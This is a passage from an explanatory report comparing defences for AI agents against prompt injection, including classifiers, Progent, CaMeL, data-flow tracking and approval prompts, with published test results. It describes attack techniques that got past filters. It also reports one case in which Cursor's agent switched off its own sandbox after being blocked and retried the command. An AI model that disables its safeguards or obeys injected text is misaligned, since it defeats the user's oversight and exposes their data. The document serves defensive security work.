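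| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

In the same researchers' tests, fixed attacks had succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. The classifiers failed partly because many successful texts did not look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as routine record-keeping required by company policy. A classifier strict enough to block that text would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

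These percentages don't predict how often a real attack would succeed. The researchers gave their attacker ample computing power and, when it attacked classifiers, the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider would rarely see. They used different tests for different defences, and two of the 12 defences mainly address jailbreaks. But the results show that blocking most attacks on a fixed list is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

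A weaker attacker can also get past these filters. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) let a language model revise each attack text over only six rounds. The model learned nothing about the defence except whether the attack had worked. On GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%.

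The filters PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier blocked the most fixed attacks, but they also removed harmless text that the agents needed. As a result, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model.

Ma and colleagues also found that an agent is easier to hijack when its user leaves more decisions to outside text. On GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, but in 54.2% when the request was something like "do everything on my to-do list". In the second case, an attacker can add the harmful action to the list, so it doesn't have to look like an order to the agent. A request to fix all open errors in Sentry leaves the agent similarly dependent on what it reads.

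### Limits that hold whatever the model outputs

A narrow access token holds however convincing the injected text is, though someone has to issue a new one when the task changes.

A job that strangers can start should have no publishing credentials or broad GitHub tokens, but the agent still needs a key to call its model. The program that makes the call can hold this key for the agent, as long as the agent has no tool that can read the program's files or environment variables.

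Restricted network access can still leave a way to send data out, as the lists of approved domains did. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows e-mail, where an injected instruction can make the agent send the data in a plausible message.

The agent must also not be able to lift the restriction. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes a test by Forever Security in which a web page contained a hidden command for Cursor's agent. The user approved the command with one keypress, but Cursor's sandbox blocked it. The agent then switched off the sandbox and tried the command again, although the page did not include an instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026.

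### Progent: rules for each tool call

A token usually grants the same rights for every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sets narrower limits for each task. It sits between the agent and its tools, checks every call against a list of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can cover the details of a call as well as the tool, so it might allow messages to only one person.

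In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an e-mail from Alice. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that e-mail. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules allow messages to that name only. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send e-mail, so the attempt fails.

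Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes and updates them. That model also reads outside text, and an attacker might persuade it to add a permission. Progent therefore has ordinary software compare the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update needs approval if it allows any call that the previous policy did not. In the researchers' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

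Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. These tests used GPT-4o and assumed a careless user who approved every new permission. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion of it, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

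Those attacks came from fixed lists, against which the classifiers had also looked effective. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports a small independent test of an attack written specifically for Progent. On a weak open model, ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the tailored attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. The researchers used a single template for the tailored attack and don't claim that Progent would resist a stronger one. In larger tests by Ma and colleagues, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. Progent reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points across the models.

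Progent checks tool calls but not their purpose, so it could not have stopped the misleading code review in the GitInject tests. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people easily make mistakes when they write the rules themselves. Even a correct rule can be too broad, since permission to comment on an issue doesn't limit what the comment may contain.

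### CaMeL: labels that follow the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, checks the contents of permitted calls. Like spotlighting, it labels data by origin, but ordinary software enforces the labels, so the system doesn't rely on a model to respect them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains that one model plans the task, another reads untrusted text, and a program called an interpreter carries out the plan. Every value has a label recording where it came from ("Sources") and who may read it ("Readers").

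Suppose the owner of a public repository asks an agent to find the file blamed in the newest issue and reply with the file's first lines. A stranger wrote the issue and blamed a file in the owner's private repository.

1. The planning model sees the owner's request but not the issue. It writes a short program: fetch the issue, extract the file name, open the file, post the first lines.
2. The interpreter fetches the issue. Its label gives the stranger as the source and everyone as permitted readers.
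3. The reading model, which has no tools, extracts the name of the private file. The name also carries a label with the stranger as its source.
4. The interpreter opens the file. The label on its contents allows only members of the private repository to read them.
5. The program asks to post the lines as a public comment. The interpreter checks the label against a policy that public comments may contain only text everyone may read, and refuses.

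If the issue also contained an order to delete a file, that order would have no effect, because the planning model never sees it and the reading model cannot add a step. The label on the file's contents stopped the comment. Separating the models would not have prevented the leak by itself, because the plan already included opening a file and posting from it, and the stranger needed only to supply the wrong file name.

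The owner may want a stricter rule that a stranger's text must not influence anything the agent writes on a public page. The policy then also has to check the sources of what the agent writes. In step 4, the stranger counts as a source of the file's contents, even though he didn't write them, because his text determined which file the agent opened. The interpreter can then refuse the comment for that reason alone.

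Tracking this kind of influence is difficult. Cai and Wen (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that a tracker must still recognise outside text after a model has reworded it, used it to make a decision or stored it in memory for a later session. In a test of 400 scenarios, their tracker found these connections better than Fides, an earlier system that uses similar labels. However, it analyses what an agent has already done, so it can help investigate an attack but not block one.

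The stricter rule would also block an honest reply. If the issue correctly named a public file, the stranger's text would still have determined what the agent posted. To allow the reply, the owner would have to approve the comment or add an exception to the policy.

According to results from CaMeL's developers, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

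The loss may be greater in everyday work. *AgentDyn* (2026) used more open-ended tasks, in which outside text can contain instructions that the agent needs to follow. Nearly all defences that had done almost perfectly on older benchmarks struggled on these tasks. A plan written before the agent reads anything suits a task with known steps, but a developer who asks an agent why a test fails doesn't know the steps in advance.

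CaMeL's protection also depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that systems like CaMeL normally trust whatever the user types, so a stranger's message gains the user's authority when the user pastes it in. They add that CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels, which leak information indirectly without passing it through a checked value.

### Four kinds of defence in rebuilt incidents

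The ROGUE-AI study by Wang and colleagues added defences to 62 of its 108 rebuilt incidents, using defences from the original reports or the vendors' fixes. For 25 of the incidents, it also included an adaptive variant that tried to get around the defence. The table adds up the results for all five models, except in the last column, which covers only GPT-5.6-luna. That model completed 94 of 234 tasks without a defence.

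| Kind of defence | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm, adaptive variant | Tasks completed by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | Not given |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowlists and narrow credentials | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) | 57 of 120 (48%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested | 7 of 27 (26%) |
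| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) | 18 of 27 (67%) |

Checks on tool calls failed against the adaptive variants when the checks looked for a particular form of an action. For example, one check searched the text of outgoing messages for account balances but didn't search attachments, so the attacker asked for the balances in an attached file. Data-flow tracking did better because it followed the data whatever form the message took. Its three failures were with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

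The percentages don't rank the defences fairly, because the researchers tested each kind on different incidents, including some without an attacker. They tested instructions and labels in only three adaptive sessions per model. Still, the results agree with Nasr and colleagues' finding that attackers can get around defences that depend on how a text or action looks.

Task completion with confirmation also varied by model. GPT-5.6-luna completed a smaller share of its tasks when it had to ask the simulated user, probably because it stopped to wait or the user refused a necessary step. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without a defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of 27 tasks (78%) with confirmation and 154 of 234 (66%) without a defence. The mix of tasks differed here too, so these figures aren't evidence that confirmation helps or hinders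 agents in general.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

The simulated user in these tests approved only actions that the task required and never got tired. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), coding agents typically ask before running terminal commands, opening files outside the project or deleting anything. So many requests can cause approval fatigue, where people agree without reading or choose an option that stops the questions.

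In November 2026, the security firm Apiiro reported a side effect of Claude Code's "Yes, and don't ask again" option. When a developer chooses it, Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project folder. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro found 104,185 of these files in public GitHub repositories, containing 2,539 secrets. The secrets included an administrator's cloud key and the password to a database of medical records.

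Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program automatically tells Git to ignore the file, so people must have created and published these copies by hand. According to Apiiro's report, that protection can fail because the instruction is stored on the developer's own computer and doesn't travel with the project, so it has no effect on a copy elsewhere. Claude was also listed as co-author of the change to the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, which suggests that people didn't do it all by hand. Cherny said Anthropic was looking into ways to prevent such leaks.

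These leaks needed no injected instruction, and Apiiro didn't measure how often people read a prompt before agreeing. About 2% of the repositories with such a file exposed a secret, based on the larger of Cybernews's two totals for affected repositories. But the finding shows that a click meant to save time can leave a lasting record that the developer never looks at. The saved permission also removes a chance to notice an attack later, because the same command will run without another prompt.

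Cherny recommends Claude Code's "auto mode" instead of lists of permitted commands. Auto mode reduces the number of permission prompts, but it relies on a model to judge which commands are safe. AI Now Institute researchers got their hidden program to run in a similar mode.

Fewer and more specific approval prompts would help. Progent prompts the user only when a task needs a new permission, and approval by hash requires another prompt only when something has changed. Prompts should also state the consequence of approval, for example that a comment containing text from a private repository will become public.

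### The dispute over trusted folders

Some editors ask for approval once for a whole project. VS Code's Workspace Trust asks whether the developer trusts a folder before enabling features that could run code in it. Forever Security and two vendors disagree about how much that approval should permit.

Forever found that a web page stored in a project could read files anywhere on the computer when a developer opened it in the browser built into VS Code, Codex or Claude Desktop. In its demonstration, the developer asked the assistant to set up a project and clicked a link it offered. The page then collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, citing Workspace Trust, and OpenAI had not replied.

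Forever's Gal Weizman answered that the trust prompt gives users no protection, because an assistant is unusable in a project the developer doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". This overstates the case, because the prompt can protect someone who declines it, and he gave no figures on how many people do.

His argument about what the prompt should cover is stronger. VS Code and Claude Desktop already tried to confine such a page to its project folder, but their check missed background scripts that the page could start. If trusting a project meant giving its pages access to the whole disk, the check would have had no purpose. Anthropic's response was also inconsistent, because it declined Forever's report but accepted one that Noma Security filed a day later. VS Code and Codex still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

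Developers often must answer the trust question before they examine the project, and they can't tell from it which later actions they are allowing. A vendor can reasonably treat a yes as permission to work inside the folder. Reading files elsewhere or sending them out should require separate permission.

### An issue-sorting agent with less to lose

Cline's agent had far more access than it needed to sort issues. A safer version would only read issues and choose labels for them. It would run without a person approving each step, but it would have no shell, no web access and no way to write files.

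When a new issue arrives, a small program sends its title and text to the model with a list of permitted labels. The model returns a label, and the program rejects any output that isn't on the list. The program then applies the label using a token limited to issues in this one repository. The model never has the token, so it can't use it to edit an issue or post a comment. The program also holds the key for calling the model.

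The job does not read from or write to the shared build cache. Release jobs run separately, download fresh copies of their libraries and do not share their publishing credentials. Wang and colleagues recommend the same principle of least privilege when they advise keeping production credentials in an account the agent cannot use.

| What an injected instruction asks for | What happens |
|---|---|
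| Install a package or run a command | Nothing, because the agent has no shell |
| Put harmful files in the build cache | Nothing, because the job cannot write to the cache |
| Publish a release | Nothing, because the job has no publishing credentials |
| Post a secret in a comment | The program rejects the output, because it is not a permitted label |
| Choose a particular label | The program applies it if the model obeys |

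Developers could add spotlighting or a classifier, but the design doesn't rely on either. Unlike the agent Cline wanted, the design can't test a reported bug or write the reporter a helpful answer. A maintainer could use a separate agent to draft answers, with a person checking each one before it is posted.

The agent can still choose the wrong label, and will sometimes do so even when nobody is attacking it. An attacker could get a serious security report marked as a duplicate, or fill the urgent list with junk. Data-flow tracking wouldn't solve this, because the issue's text is supposed to determine the label. Maintainers can limit the damage by keeping every issue visible, checking a sample of the labels and never letting the agent close an issue.

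Some projects use labels to launch tests or assign work to a coding agent, so an outsider who controls such a label could start a job with much broader access. The permitted list should leave out any label that triggers another workflow. Strangers can also increase the project's costs by opening many long issues, so the program should limit text length and the number of runs per day.

The injected instruction also stays in the issue after the agent has added a label. If a maintainer later asks a coding agent to fix the bug, that agent will read the same text, and it may have a shell and access to private repositories.
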